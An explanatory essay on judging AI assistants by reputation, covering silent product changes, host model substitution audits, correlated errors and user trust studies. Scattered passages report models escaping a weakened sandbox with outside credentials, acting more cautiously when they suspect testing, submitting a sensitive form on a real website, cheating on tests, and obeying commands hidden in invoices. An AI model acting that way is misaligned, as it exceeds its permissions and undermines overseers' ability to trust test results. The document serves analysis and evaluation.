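| 10–15 April | High | No | No |
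| 16–19 April | High | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | No | No |

The product changed six times in under seven weeks while the model's name and weights stayed the same. Anyone who tried it for a few days in March and again in mid-April would have compared two different configurations.

The endpoint, the address where programs send requests directly to a model, was unaffected. A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through it would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results. Test scores from an endpoint can therefore stay accurate for the model after they stop being accurate for a product that runs on it.

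Anthropic announced in the program that it had lowered the reasoning effort and explained why. It later added more notices telling users they could change the setting, but most kept the default. In the terms of Schlicker and colleagues' model, the cue was available, but people did not necessarily detect it or use it well.

### An upgrade can remove a fault

An old record can also make a new version look worse than it is. Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. When the sandbox was deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Pogorelec reports a figure of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2. A customer who judged the new model by the old record would overestimate the rate more than twelvefold.

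Mythos 5.1, the version in between, showed no clear sign of steady improvement. On 31 August, the day before the model's release, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that recent break-ins by the company's models during tests reflected motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the model's results on standard safety tests as mixed compared with Mythos 5. It also raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made Anthropic less certain.

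*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a large improvement in Mythos 5.2, but the result comes from Anthropic's own tests under controlled conditions. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, so part of the improvement may reflect better behaviour in tests than in real use.

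Outside evaluators can also have trouble keeping up with versions. METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. But its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. In a related assessment, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early".

### Why users miss a decline

Users' impressions are an uncertain guide to whether a product has changed. Willison (2023) suspected in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws because the novelty had worn off. But Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints about Claude Code were based on real problems. Users in a single office might not be able to tell these two situations apart.

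A test can distinguish them, but it has to be fairly large. Suppose an assistant's accuracy at reading invoices falls from 90% to 80%, and the bookkeeper tests it on *n* invoices before the change and *n* different ones afterwards. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, which statisticians call 5% significance. She also wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which they call 80% power. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, the usual approximation is

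*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the chosen significance and power. The expression in square brackets measures how much luck affects the two scores. Here it is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the squared difference in accuracy is 0.01, so *n* is 7.84 × 25, or 196. She needs about 200 invoices before the change and 200 after it.

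| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Invoices needed before, and again after | Months of work on each side, at 50 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 60 | about 1 |
| 90% | 80% | 200 | 4 |
| 90% | 85% | 680 | 14 |
| 98% | 96% | 1,140 | 23 |

If she compared 20 invoices from before with 20 from after, she would detect the fall from 90% to 80% only about one time in seven. Waiting for more invoices doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer may change the product again while she collects them.

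Intermittent faults are much harder to detect. If a fault lowers accuracy from 90% to 40% but affects only 1% of requests, overall accuracy falls to 89.5%. Detecting that drop would take about 58,000 invoices on each side of the comparison. A developer handles enough requests for such a test, but it usually doesn't know which answers were correct. Anthropic had to rely largely on feedback, and it says that specific, reproducible examples from users enabled it to find the problems of spring 2026.

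### Dated versions, change notes and repeated tests

Many developers let customers choose a dated version of a model through the endpoint, so that a program keeps using the same weights after a newer version comes out. This makes old test results more relevant. It mainly helps deployers, since people who use a finished app can rarely choose the version. It also doesn't prevent changes to the surrounding product or serving faults, which in 2025 affected models that customers had selected by name. If another company serves the model, it may also have altered its copy. Developers eventually retire old versions, and a customer who stays with one misses later fixes. For example, a customer who kept Mythos 5 for stability would also have kept its behaviour in the sandbox test.

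Users can learn from change notes when an old reputation may no longer apply. In 2023 Willison thought the lack of such notes might be the biggest part of the ChatGPT story, because nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed without documentation. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI admitted that its notes had contained too little information and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. But a developer can only describe effects it knows about. If Anthropic had announced its word limits on 16 April, it could have said that answers would be shorter, but not that the code would be worse, because it did not know that yet.

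Repeating the same tests can reveal unannounced changes. *ChatLog* (2023), an early attempt to track ChatGPT this way, asked it questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals, treating it as a black box that might change at any time. Chen and colleagues also recommended continuous monitoring.

The bookkeeper could do this on a small scale by keeping a set of invoices whose correct entries she has checked herself. She should run them through the product she uses, with the same instructions and settings each time. Using the same invoices also makes the test more sensitive, because differences in difficulty between invoices no longer affect the comparison. Suppose that after an update, 12% of the invoices go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy still falls by 10 points, but about 110 invoices are now enough to detect the drop, instead of 200 before the update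 and a different 200 after it.

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. At 5% significance, twelve independent monthly comparisons would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years in which nothing changed. She can reduce false alarms by repeating the test on other invoices before she acts on an apparent decline. Fixed tests also miss problems they don't cover, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy. A test whose questions all have the same answer can mislead, as the one with only prime numbers did. If she publishes her invoices, a developer may eventually train on them, which would raise the model's score without making it better at ordinary work.

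### Does a habit of disclosure carry over?

A developer's habits may outlast any of its models. If a company has admitted and fixed faults before, customers have some reason to expect it to do the same with the next version, even though nobody can predict what the next fault will be.

Anthropic's record supports part of this argument. It published detailed explanations of both the 2025 and the 2026 problems. The full explanation in 2025 came 43 days after the earliest bug began. The 2026 explanation came on 23 April, 50 days after the change of 4 March and nine days after *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints. If the bookkeeper's assistant had a similar fault, she might reasonably expect a frank account, but she would enter 70 or 80 invoices before reading it.

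Anthropic's record of preventing new problems is weaker. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that the company was changing its internal processes to avoid similar disruptions. Less than six months later, another series of problems began, and Anthropic again had difficulty distinguishing the complaints from normal variation. The earlier repairs may have worked, since the new problems were in the product and not in the servers, but they did not protect customers from another long decline in quality.

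OpenAI's disclosures improved under criticism. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had called the company's initial statement "relatively thin" and was delighted by the fuller account of 2 May. This suggests a developer's openness depends partly on whether outsiders demand it, so openness could decline if they lost interest.

These accounts also dealt with problems that users had already noticed, so they are weaker evidence that a company would disclose something its customers could not see, such as an assistant that often miscategorises expenses. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is more relevant because it describes cases from the company's own tests and internal work, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Few customers could have discovered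 this. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't check every detail.

Anthropic also publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months. A regular schedule is useful because customers can notice when a report is missing. But the developer still chooses what to include and can abandon the schedule, as leading developers have abandoned some of their safety pledges.

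When Anthropic explained its server bugs in 2025, Willison wrote in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* that he was glad of the detail but that the company's reputation for serving its models reliably had suffered notably. A customer who merged these two judgements into one general impression might trust Claude's answers more because Anthropic had explained their errors well.

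## Whose reputation counts when products share a model?

The bookkeeper may never deal with the developer. Suppose she buys her assistant from an accounting software company that has never trained a model and doesn't run one. Several firms then affect how well the product reads an invoice, and each has its own reputation.

### From the developer to the screen

The developer trains the model, which sets its weights. A hosting company runs the model and answers requests at an endpoint. The deployer, here the accounting software company, sends requests to that endpoint and builds a product around the replies. A router or reseller may take the deployer's requests and choose a host for each one. One company can do all of this, but models with public weights often pass through several firms. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that free weights do not make a large model cheap to run.

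A host can cut its costs by rounding the model's weights so that each takes up fewer bits, which is called quantization. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 series has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At 8 bits they take up half as much, so the host needs fewer expensive chips, but the rounding changes the answers slightly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists other changes a host may make without renaming the model, including further training, adding safety filters, rewriting prompts, altering default settings and sending some requests to a related model.

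The deployer writes the assistant's instructions, filters its answers and may also train the model on its own data. It also decides what the assistant can look up, a step engineers call retrieval. An assistant that can see how the bookkeeper recorded a supplier's earlier invoices has less to guess. Even an excellent model will make wrong entries if it retrieves last year's list of accounts.

Users see little of this. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked many models for today's date through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other companies' endpoints. The question came to 12 tokens (pieces of words) with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,247 with xAI's Grok 4.7, because somebody had added more than 1,200 tokens of text to it. Parikh could not read that text or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

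### One model under two brands

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a tool for writing software, released a model called Composer 2 without telling customers that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In Cursor's forum, under *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user asked about reports that Kimi's name had appeared in a web address. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) says that Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed it. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery.

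It is hard to say whose model Composer 2 is. According to Cursor, only about a quarter of the computation went into the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's further training changed its test scores. But computation is a poor guide to where faults come from, since a fault in Kimi K2.5 would remain if Cursor's training didn't affect it. Cursor also held its commercial licence through a third company, the host Fireworks. Customers who judged the product by Cursor's name alone had no reason to look up Moonshot's record. That record may soon stop being relevant, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch.

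Writer, which sells AI products to businesses, was more open about its model Palmyra x6. Parikh notes that Writer's own report names GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the base. A customer who remembers that a Z.ai model was among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test therefore has a reason to ask how Palmyra x6 behaves. Writer has not named a base for the previous version, Palmyra X5. In their answers to Parikh's questions, Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match, though similar answers don't prove that one model derives from the other.

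An older Writer model matched Google's Text Unicorn even more closely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Anyone who rated Text Unicorn highly because of Google's name and the other model poorly because they had never heard of Writer would have been wrong about at least one of them.

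The same mistake can lead a customer to switch products for little benefit. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant gets 10% of invoices wrong, 8% because of the model and 2% because of the deployer's instructions and software. If she moves to a more respected deployer that uses the same model in the same way, the error rate will still be 8% even if the new instructions and software are flawless.

Two products that share a model can still behave differently, because each deployer chooses its own instructions. Kouremetis's experiment showed that instructions alone can greatly change how often a model cheats. If one product obeys commands hidden in an invoice, customers of the other have good reason to test for the same weakness, but their product may not have it.

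### A famous name on the wrong model

The opposite error is to trust a well-known model's name when the host serves something else. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. They give the same prompts, such as the opening words of Wikipedia paragraphs, to the host and to their own copy of the model, run from the developer's published weights. They then compare the answers in pairs, counting the positions where the characters match.

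If the host runs the same model, an answer from the host should match one from the trusted copy about as often as two answers from the same source match each other. The test statistic is

*average match within the copy's answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two*

For example, if the average match is 30% within each source but 25% between them, the statistic is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. It should be close to zero if the models are identical. The researchers recalculate it many times with both sets of answers drawn from the trusted copy to see how large it could become by chance.

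In the summer of 2024, "Model Equality Testing" checked whether 31 endpoints from nine hosts, each offering one of four Llama models, matched Meta's weights, and 11 failed. At the 1% threshold used, fewer than one failure would be expected if every host had served the weights faithfully. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the outputs of its smallest Llama 3 model were about as far from those of Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Only two of the nine hosts disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares this interest and says that no host saw the results before publication. Hosts have changed their software since then, so these results can't be used to rate them today.

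A failed test also does not mean the answers are worse. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that compressing a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights lowered its score on a broad knowledge test only from 78.2% to 77.8%. However, compressing the version with 8 billion weights lowered its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 15%.

Cai and colleagues mainly studied whether a dishonest host could avoid detection. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much, because the host can instruct it to give another name. Programs they trained to tell a compressed model's text from the original's did no better than guessing. A host can also use the compressed model for only some requests. When it did so for one request in five, Gao and colleagues' method flagged it about as rarely as it would flag an honest host. A host can also recognise well-known test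 questions and send only those to the real model.

Special hardware could certify which model is running. In Cai and colleagues' trial, using it reduced the system's output by less than 3% when the system handled 64 requests at once. But the host has to install the hardware, which a dishonest host would not want to do.

### Audits of resellers and routers

Newer audits suggest that the risk depends heavily on where a customer buys access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer famous models without documenting how they reach them. Customers use these resellers because they are cheaper or because the developer doesn't serve their country. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three of them, with eight models each. They identified the models by their answers to chosen questions, a fingerprinting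 method that was right 96% of the time in a trial on endpoints whose models were known.

Of the 24 endpoints, 11 appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. Some of the substitutes were cheap. One reseller's GPT-4o mini, for example, resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. But four appeared to be larger or newer than the advertised model, including two endpoints that offered Gemini 2.0 Flash and seemed to run its successor. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model from 2024, yet they were only 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small would normally do far worse, so the fingerprint may have been wrong, or the resellers may have used GPT-5 for some questions.

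The largest loss of accuracy occurred at endpoints that passed the identity test. Three resellers' endpoints had fingerprints that matched the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they averaged 37% on medical exam questions, while Google's own endpoint scored 83.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off most of the model's reasoning to save money. A correct model name therefore does not guarantee the performance that made the model famous. Customers could not protect themselves by paying more either, because price had no detectable relation to the loss of accuracy in this small sample.

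In October 2026, Parikh audited 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a more open part of the market. The method identifies a model from its one-word answers to questions such as "Name a sound", because each model tends to repeat certain answers. Forty answers were enough to pick out the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. Ninety-two of the endpoints matched their advertised model. Of the other four, one was Google's Gemma 4 sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and it identified itself as Gemma 4 when asked. Another matched its advertised model with reasoning switched off. The remaining two are unresolved, and one of them is run by the developer Mistral itself.

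The three audits asked slightly different questions, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Audit | Where | Endpoints | Answers differed detectably from the comparison | Looked like a different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Nine hosts of Llama models | 31 | 11 (35%) | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2025 | Three undocumented resellers | 24 | 14 (58%) | 11 (46%) |
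| Parikh, October 2026 | Hosts on OpenRouter | 96 | 22 (23%) | 4 (4%), one confirmed |

On a documented service, a model's name is usually accurate, but it leaves much about the model's behavior unspecified. On OpenRouter, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before nearly every answer at 11 of its 15 endpoints and never did at three others.

### Do different names mean different errors?

Hidden connections between products matter even more if the bookkeeper uses one assistant to check another. She might buy a second assistant from a different company and have both read every invoice, so that she reviews only the invoices where they disagree. The benefit depends on the assistants' error correlation, the degree to which they fail on the same cases.

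If each assistant is wrong with probability *p* and their errors correlate at *ρ*, then

*chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)*

Suppose two assistants are each wrong on 10% of invoices. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of invoices. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. In that case, when the first assistant gets an invoice wrong, the second is also wrong 64% of the time.

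Adding more assistants helps less when their judgements are correlated. If every pair has the same correlation, *ρ*, averaging the judgements of *n* assistants is as precise as averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, three assistants are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4, independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to less than 1.7.

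| Error correlation | Both of two assistants wrong | Three assistants are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3.0 independent ones |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0 |

Two products that run on the same model in nearly the same way belong near the bottom of the table, whatever their brands. Products that run on different models could fall anywhere in it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared six arrangements of AI fact-checkers with the single AI judge that each was meant to replace. A measure closely related to correlation, and equal to it when both sides are equally accurate, ranged from 0.34 to 0.65, so a correlation of 0.6 is plausible but towards the high end.

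Kim and colleagues studied how often models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 71 models to the 14,000 questions mentioned above, the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 others, and ratings by 20 models of how well résumés fitted job descriptions. When two of the 71 models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce 33%. Among the 349 models, where most questions had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

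This 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the same as a correlation of 0.6. Out of 1,000 invoices, two assistants with a correlation of 0.6 would both be wrong on 64. If they gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the bookkeeper would see no disagreement on about 38 incorrect invoices. With independent errors and the same rate of agreement, there would be only six such invoices. An invoice total has many more possible wrong values than a multiple-choice question, so the rate of agreement could be lower for amounts, but it could easily be as high for expense categories.

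### The effect of a shared developer

Choosing a model from a different developer reduces shared errors only a little. Among the 71 models, a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. Among the 349 models, all with public weights, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture another 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy added about 5. For the résumé ratings, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

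Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. The researchers therefore calculate

*similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

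A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. Different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the score also reflects the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. The bookkeeper would naturally choose two of the best assistants from two respected developers, which is the kind of pair most likely to share mistakes.

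*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives three reasons why models from different companies fail in similar ways. Developers train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base model or train on its output, and test their models on the same benchmarks. Another possible reason is that some mistakes are easier to make than others, for people as well as models.

These correlations come mostly from multiple-choice tests, and many of the models are now old. Newer work shows a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer didn't always win the vote.

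A second model can still be useful if it makes different errors, and tests can reveal that better than brand names can. In the fact-checking study, the errors of a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large judge from Alibaba's Qwen family were more alike than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the text of 38 models by measuring how much a computer could compress two answers together. They picked groups of five models whose answers had little structure in common. In majority votes, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

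Shared errors also affect which products look good, because developers and reviewers often use one model to grade another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without giving them the correct answers. A large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Judges gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A high grade from a model is weak evidence of quality when the two models share a base, even if they have different brands.

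### What a deployer can vouch for

The accounting software company can vouch for what it controls. It chose the model and the host, wrote the instructions and decided which of the bookkeeper's records the assistant can see. If it has sold reliable software for twenty years, it has shown that it understands ledgers and responds to complaints. But it earned that reputation mostly with programs that follow fixed rules, and a model that guesses at a smudged total can fail in ways the company has never had to handle.

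A company that builds its assistant on somebody else's model can't guarantee that the model is free of faults, or that the assistant's errors differ from a rival's. But it can name its supplier, which lets customers look up the model's test results and incidents. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of endpoints, applies a similar standard of openness to hosts. It penalises undisclosed changes to a model but not compression that the host advertises.

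A deployer is also much better placed than its customers to check what its host is serving. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from each of five short lists, such as letters, numbers or colours, 50 times and compare its choices with those of a trusted copy. For the four models whose costs they examined, the 250 requests cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents, and the test was right more than 99.5% of the time.

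But the test works properly only if both copies have the same instructions and settings. When the researchers made large changes to the settings of GPT-6 Sol, every audit raised an alarm even though the model hadn't changed. The bookkeeper can't remove the deployer's instructions from a finished app, so she couldn't tell whether an alarm meant the model was different. Parikh's questions are less affected by added instructions. They identified the right model 91% to 94% of the time when a short instruction was added, but an accounting assistant may have pages of instructions.

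The most useful evidence the deployer can offer is a test of the finished product. If the deployer has run 2,000 real invoices through the assistant and found 80 errors, it can estimate the error rate at roughly 3.1% to 4.9%, whichever firms caused the errors. That estimate applies only to similar invoices, and only until the deployer rewrites the instructions, the host compresses the model or the developer replaces it.

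## Do people give the name the right weight?

Few customers see such a test, so many rely on the developer's name instead. The name is a poor guide to choosing between two leading assistants, so customers could easily give it too much weight, though after a failure they may give it too little.

### Identical feedback from two makers

Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, gave 42 students at an American university a practice job interview. Some days later the students went online to see an assessment they believed came from an AI system, though researchers had coded the answers by hand, in the same way for everyone. The assessment rated each answer from 0 to 100 for conciseness and for anxiety, and suggested improvements.

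Only the description of the system differed. Half of the students read that a graduate student had built it, using a decision tree (a simple method) and 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that it came from Meta AI, used a deep neural network, and had learned from 63 million news articles as well as some interviews. Everyone had to pass a short quiz on the description before continuing.

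The students had already rated six of their own answers, and they rated them again while they could see the system's ratings. Those who believed Meta had made the system shifted their ratings further towards the system's. The published test statistic implies that a random student from the Meta group would shift more than a random student from the other group about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if the description made no difference. The Meta group also agreed more with the system's suggestions and was more willing to apply them.

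Stated trust did not differ significantly. The same calculation gives about 60%, too close to 50% to distinguish from chance with a sample of 42.

Meta's name might account for all of the effect or none of it, because the experiment changed the developer, the algorithm, the training data and a label ("Basic" or "Advanced") all at once. The students came from computer science courses, so the technical details probably meant more to them than they would to a bookkeeper.

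The result also doesn't prove that the students were wrong to respond as they did. A neural network from a large laboratory would normally analyse text better than a decision tree trained on 150 transcripts, and the students had no reason to suspect that both descriptions were false. The feedback was also reasonably good in both groups, so the students who followed it more closely may have benefited. Chu and colleagues leave open whether the description would have the same effect on people who received poor feedback.

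### What people say about their reasons

In surveys, reputation seems to matter little to users' trust. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate seven qualities of ChatGPT and their overall trust in it. Reputation had a correlation of only 0.23 with trust, compared with 0.55 for expertise. Given the sample size, the true correlation for reputation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.40. In a regression that included all seven qualities, reputation had almost no association with trust (coefficient −0.01).

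Reputation may still have influenced trust. Suppose a student trusts ChatGPT because she thinks it is expert, and she thinks so partly because of what she has heard about it. Reputation then affects her trust through perceived expertise. A regression that holds perceived expertise constant removes this effect, so the coefficient on reputation would be near zero. The students also all rated the same product, so the survey shows how trust varies with opinions of one name but can't show what would happen if the name changed.

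People asked why they trust a model may also mention the quality they want instead of the sign they inferred it from. In *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 25 software practitioners what would influence their trust in AI models. Between 94% and 100% chose accuracy, depending on the task. But nobody can see how accurate a model is before checking its work, so a programmer who trusts it "because it is accurate" may be relying on its name without saying so.

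The practitioners who were new to these models said they did not value the source's reputation, while more experienced ones said it had some importance, though less than accuracy. In another survey, *Exploratory Insights into Barriers and Open Practices for Computational Reproducibility*, 56% of researchers said a reputable source was important when they reuse other people's code, and 84% said good documentation was important.

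Chu and colleagues explain their mixed results by distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person can follow advice without much confidence in its source, for instance because following it takes little effort. The distinction is sound but only partly fits their data. Changing a rating is behaviour, but willingness to apply the feedback was measured by questionnaire, as trust was. The trust scores also leaned in the same direction as the other measures, so an effect on trust might have appeared in a larger sample.

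### Code from a "reputable" source

Earlier experiments on computer code isolate reputation better. In *Application of the Heuristic-Systematic Model to Computer Code Trustworthiness*, Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues (2017) found that professional programmers rated code as more trustworthy when it was labeled as coming from a reputable source. A second, online study largely replicated the result.

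Walter, Gamble and colleagues (2017) describe the materials in *Developing a Mechanism to Study Code Trustworthiness*, and first tried them out on 12 people. The materials were 18 pieces of Java code, one for each combination of source ("reputable" or "unknown"), three levels of readability and three levels of organisation. The researchers had deliberately made some of the code harder to read or worse organised, but all of it worked as intended.

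In *The Influence of Personality on Code Reuse* (2019), Ryan, Walter and colleagues showed the same materials to 73 programmers and asked whether they would use each piece of code. An estimated 90% would use code from a reputable source, compared with 83% for code from an unknown one. A word about the source at the top of the page therefore shifted decisions by about seven percentage points, even though the programmers could read the code themselves.

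Each combination was a single piece of code, so the "reputable" and "unknown" pieces differed in content as well as in label, and the label's true effect may be larger or smaller than measured. Of the 73 programmers, 66 would have used the readable, well-organised piece labelled unknown, while 56 would have used the one labelled reputable. Some other difference between those two pieces evidently mattered more than the label did.

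Ryan and colleagues used the words "reputable" and "unknown" because people have mixed feelings about real companies such as Microsoft. This made the experiment cleaner, but it also gave the programmers a judgment of the source. A bookkeeper who sees a developer's name has to rely on her own opinion of the developer, and she may not have one.

This experiment can't show that people give reputation too much weight either. All the code worked, so it was always safe to use, and the programmers' extra caution towards unknown sources made them reject good code. If some of the reputable code had been faulty, the same label could have led them to accept it.

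### From one answer to the next

A customer who correctly judges what a name indicates about one task can still apply that judgement to too many other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one question to another. Participants estimated how likely an AI model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, and never named a model.

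For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. For example, they didn't conclude from a correct answer about a television comedy that the model could do arithmetic. Errors affected them more than successes. A program trained on their judgements predicted a 46% chance that they would change their minds after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. This can be reasonable, because an error is more informative than a success to someone who expected the model to succeed.

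The Edinburgh students distinguished between tasks as well. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.05 for summarising and 2.19 for finding references. People therefore don't treat a good name as a guarantee for everything, but they can still misjudge a model's limits. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, a model worked out where one footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People then expected it to solve an almost identical puzzle about another player, but it failed to do so.

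Mistakes like this can make a stronger model worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user with ten questions of each type tries both models briefly. She correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second is good at all mathematics. She gives the first model the ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. She gives the second model all thirty questions and gets twenty right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, she is better off with the weaker model.

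How sure she needs to be depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer costs *α* times what a right one is worth, using the model pays only when

*chance of a right answer ≥ α/(1 + α)*

The threshold for using a model is a 50% chance of a right answer when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 99% when it does 99 times as much harm. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers, giving errors more weight as the threshold rose. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best at the 50% threshold (0.569) and worst at the 99% threshold (0.379).

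The argument is stronger than these figures. At the 99% threshold, the best score was only 0.392, for Alpaca, a much smaller model. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about questions the model got wrong. The scores for Alpaca and GPT-4 both imply that people gave the model, on average, a little over a 60% chance of answering such questions correctly. They were far too confident in both models, and only slightly more so in GPT-4. These expectations were also the trained program's estimates of what people would have believed, and all eight models are now old.

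A developer's name encourages people to generalize further than they did in this experiment. Someone who admires a developer's model for writing software may expect a different model from the same developer to do her accounts well, even though she has never seen the second model at work or the first one do accounting.

### Blame that spreads to other systems

After a failure, people may pay too little attention to who made the system. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, using short descriptions of wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports that in these experiments, one AI system's failure lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than one official's failure lowered their opinion of other officials.

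Manoli and colleagues tested whether the same happens with moral judgements. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software to create an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it followed normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

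The chatbot's misconduct raised its own rating by 1.90 points, from 2.63 to 4.53, and the rating of chatbot assistants in general by 1.19 points, or 63% as much. One person's misconduct also worsened the rating of human assistants in general, by 0.82 points. The difference between 1.19 and 0.82 could be due to chance.

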